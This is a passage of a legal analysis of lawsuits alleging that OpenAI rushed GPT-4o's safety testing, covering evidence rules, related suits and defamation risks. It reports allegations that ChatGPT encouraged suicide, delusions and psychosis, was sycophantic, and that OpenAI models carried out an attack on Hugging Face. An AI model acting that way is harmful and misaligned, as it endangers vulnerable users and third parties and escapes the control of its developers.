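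The same article can be admissible to show what OpenAI knew. The Washington Post published its report on GPT-4o's testing in July 2024, and Adam began using ChatGPT regularly that September. The Raines might offer the article to show that OpenAI knew about the criticism by then and had time to check whether its tests were adequate. The jury could consider it only for that purpose, not as proof that the testing took a week.

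To prove that testing took only a week, the plaintiffs would need testimony from the people involved or the records they left. Before trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. In California, a plaintiff can also require a company to choose someone to testify on its behalf about a listed subject. That subject could be how many days the company's staff tested the final version of GPT-4o and which planned tests they did not finish.

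The most useful documents are probably the test plan, the logs of automated runs, the calendar, and the messages that asked for or approved a launch date. Logs made routinely at the time often qualify for the business records exception to the hearsay rule. A tester's email complaining about the schedule is harder to use as proof that the schedule was unsafe, but a judge could still admit it to show that her manager had received a warning.

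Sworn testimony from one case isn't automatically admissible in another. Mira Murati's account of what Altman told her about GPT-4 Turbo might be admissible against OpenAI if she were unavailable to testify, because OpenAI's lawyers had the chance to question her. But it concerns an earlier model, and courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove that someone broke a rule once by showing that he broke it another time. The Raines would need a more specific reason to use it, such as proving that Altman knew how the review process worked.

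### Can later tests count against a company?

California's Evidence Code bars a plaintiff from using a company's later precautions to prove that it had been negligent, even if they look to a layman like admissions that its earlier tests were inadequate. OpenAI, for example, now tests models with longer conversations, and after the sycophancy update it promised to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch. Without the rule, a company might hesitate to make its product safer for fear of helping the people suing it.

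The ban on using later safety measures to prove liability has important exceptions. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the ban doesn't apply to strict liability. A jury in California could therefore consider a later safeguard on the design-defect claim and be told to ignore it on the negligence claim. Federal courts apply the ban to both claims. A plaintiff may also use a later change to contradict a witness, such as one who testifies that longer tests were impossible.

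The ban may not cover the 73.5% score. OpenAI's adoption of a better test for GPT-5 looks like a precaution, but that test's result for GPT-4o is information about the old model. The Raines could compare it to an engineer's examination of a car after a crash. OpenAI would probably answer that the result came from the improved testing and can't be separated from it. A judge could reasonably accept either argument.

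OpenAI's statement on the day the Raines sued raises a similar issue. OpenAI wrote that it had learned "over time" that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" in long conversations. When it learned this is crucial to a negligence or warning claim. If staff knew before the launch, they released a model with a known fault. If they found out in March 2025, the launch tests might have been reasonable, but the family would have a stronger complaint about not being warned afterwards. The Raines allege that one or the other happened and don't yet claim to know which.

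### The other injury suits

In the motion that led to cases being grouped with *Raine*, lawyers wrote that all eight cases it covered accused OpenAI of distributing ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that five of the eight were about deaths and that two of the people who died were minors. Shared discovery could establish for all the cases how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, but each family would still have to prove what caused its own loss.

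IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more suits, which the campaigning law firm Tech Justice Law and its partners filed in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and the others concern two people who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis. Harm that develops over months is hard to trace to a week of missing tests, unless those tests would have followed users for a long time.

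The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, is suing in federal court, and his mother's estate has a separate case in the California group. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He decided only that the two suits were different enough to run at the same time, but his reasoning shows how specific the proof must be. He treated whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions that led Soelberg to harm his mother as a different question from whether it encouraged him to harm himself.

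Plaintiffs have another obstacle when a user attacks other people. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Better tests could show that a chatbot tends to encourage violence, but they couldn't have identified this gunman.

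Some plaintiffs avoid the subject of testing almost entirely. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October over a schedule that ChatGPT allegedly gave her for reducing her medication. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, reports that they claim this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. The Raines make a similar claim about psychotherapy. If a court accepts this argument, the length of testing won't matter, because a chatbot is unlicensed however long it is tested.

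### Suits by states and campaign groups

Unlike the families, state attorneys general can usually bring a case for deceptive marketing without proving that it caused a particular person's death. In these cases, rushed testing matters mainly if the company told the public otherwise.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had misrepresented how safe ChatGPT was. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models, and that safety rules should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company".

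On 14 October eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the suits all accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. The states want financial penalties, and they want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. No current test could establish that alignment, however long it ran.

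California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* reports that he accuses the company of knowingly testing a dangerous product without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that it had acted thoroughly and openly to understand and correct the models' behaviour, and that the suit singled it out for a problem all the major labs face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, has sued separately over the attack.

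In the Hugging Face suits, the plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI tested unsafely, not that it tested too briefly. Causation should be easier to prove than in the suicide cases, because OpenAI has accepted that its models carried out the attack. The parties are more likely to dispute which precautions were reasonable and what the company had told people about them.

On 12 November four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies have created a public nuisance. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups cite past cyberattacks and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

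The groups have to show that they lost money or property themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harm from AI, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*. The argument is serious, since California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. Persuading a judge to stop work at five companies will be much harder. The judge would have to weigh a possible catastrophe against the certain cost of stopping, and could order something narrower, such as outside checks.

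| Suit | Connection to pre-release testing | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* and 11 related cases | OpenAI allegedly released ChatGPT without reasonable testing | Grouped in February 2026 |
| Soelberg's estate | OpenAI allegedly put profit before users' safety | Allowed to continue, April 2026 |
| Florida State University shooting | Disputed whether OpenAI could foresee the harm | OpenAI sought dismissal, October 2026 |
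| Florida | Seeks outside oversight of new models | Request pending, November 2026 |
| Eight other states | Safety claims allegedly contradicted the design | Filed October 2026 |
| California | The testing itself allegedly lacked safeguards | Filed |
| Four non-profits | Seek a halt to new models, with or without testing | Filed November 2026 |

### What the Musk verdict decided

*Musk v. OpenAI* produced the best sworn evidence about OpenAI's safety reviews, but the case was a dispute about a charity. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to The Straits Times' *US judge dismisses Musk’s fraud claims in OpenAI case at his request*.

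The advisory jury rejected Musk's claims because he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted that finding. The ruling therefore did not settle whether his accusations were true, and the case was not about OpenAI's testing.

The verdict therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI's testing was adequate. Murati's and Rosie Campbell's testimony is sworn evidence, not a court finding, and no jury has had to decide whether to believe it on this subject.

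### Making the accusation accurately

People who publicly accuse a lab of rushing its tests can be sued for defamation. In the United States, the plaintiff generally has to show that the speaker published a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, that it harmed the plaintiff's reputation, and that the speaker was at fault. Minor errors don't matter if the substance is true, so a blogger who wrote that the tests took seven days when they took eight would be unlikely to be held liable.

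The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, a public figure must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the speaker acted with "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Altman is certainly a public figure, and OpenAI probably is one in a debate about AI safety. A little-known engineer who signed off on a test may not be, and might have to prove only that the speaker was careless. It is safer and fairer not to name such a person based on one anonymous account.

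In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to exempt statements from defamation law just because the speaker presents them as opinion. "In my opinion, they faked the tests" can still be defamatory because it implies a fact that could be proved false. By contrast, "Six days was reckless" is an opinion that readers can judge for themselves, provided the testing did take six days.

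Repeating someone else's accusation can also be defamatory, even if the writer names the source. The law protects what people write in court filings, and California also protects fair and true press reports of those filings. A writer can lose the protection for press reports by changing "the Raines allege" to "OpenAI did".

An accurate sentence about an unproved claim gives the name of whoever made the claim, the basis for it, and the company's reply. It also keeps to what the source said, which is often less than people remember.

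| Overstated | Accurate |
|---|---|
| "OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only a week." | "Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners." |
| "Altman overruled his safety team to beat Google." | "Adam Raine's parents allege that Altman overruled safety staff to launch before Google. No court has ruled on this." |
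| "Murati testified that Altman skipped a safety review." | "Murati testified that Altman falsely told her that lawyers had exempted a model from a safety review." |
| "A judge found that ChatGPT caused a murder-suicide." | "A judge let a lawsuit over a murder-suicide continue alongside a related case." |
| "A jury cleared OpenAI of neglecting safety." | "A jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI's testing was adequate." |

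Even the accurate version about Murati would be better with "wrongly" instead of "falsely", because many readers will take "falsely" to mean that Altman lied.
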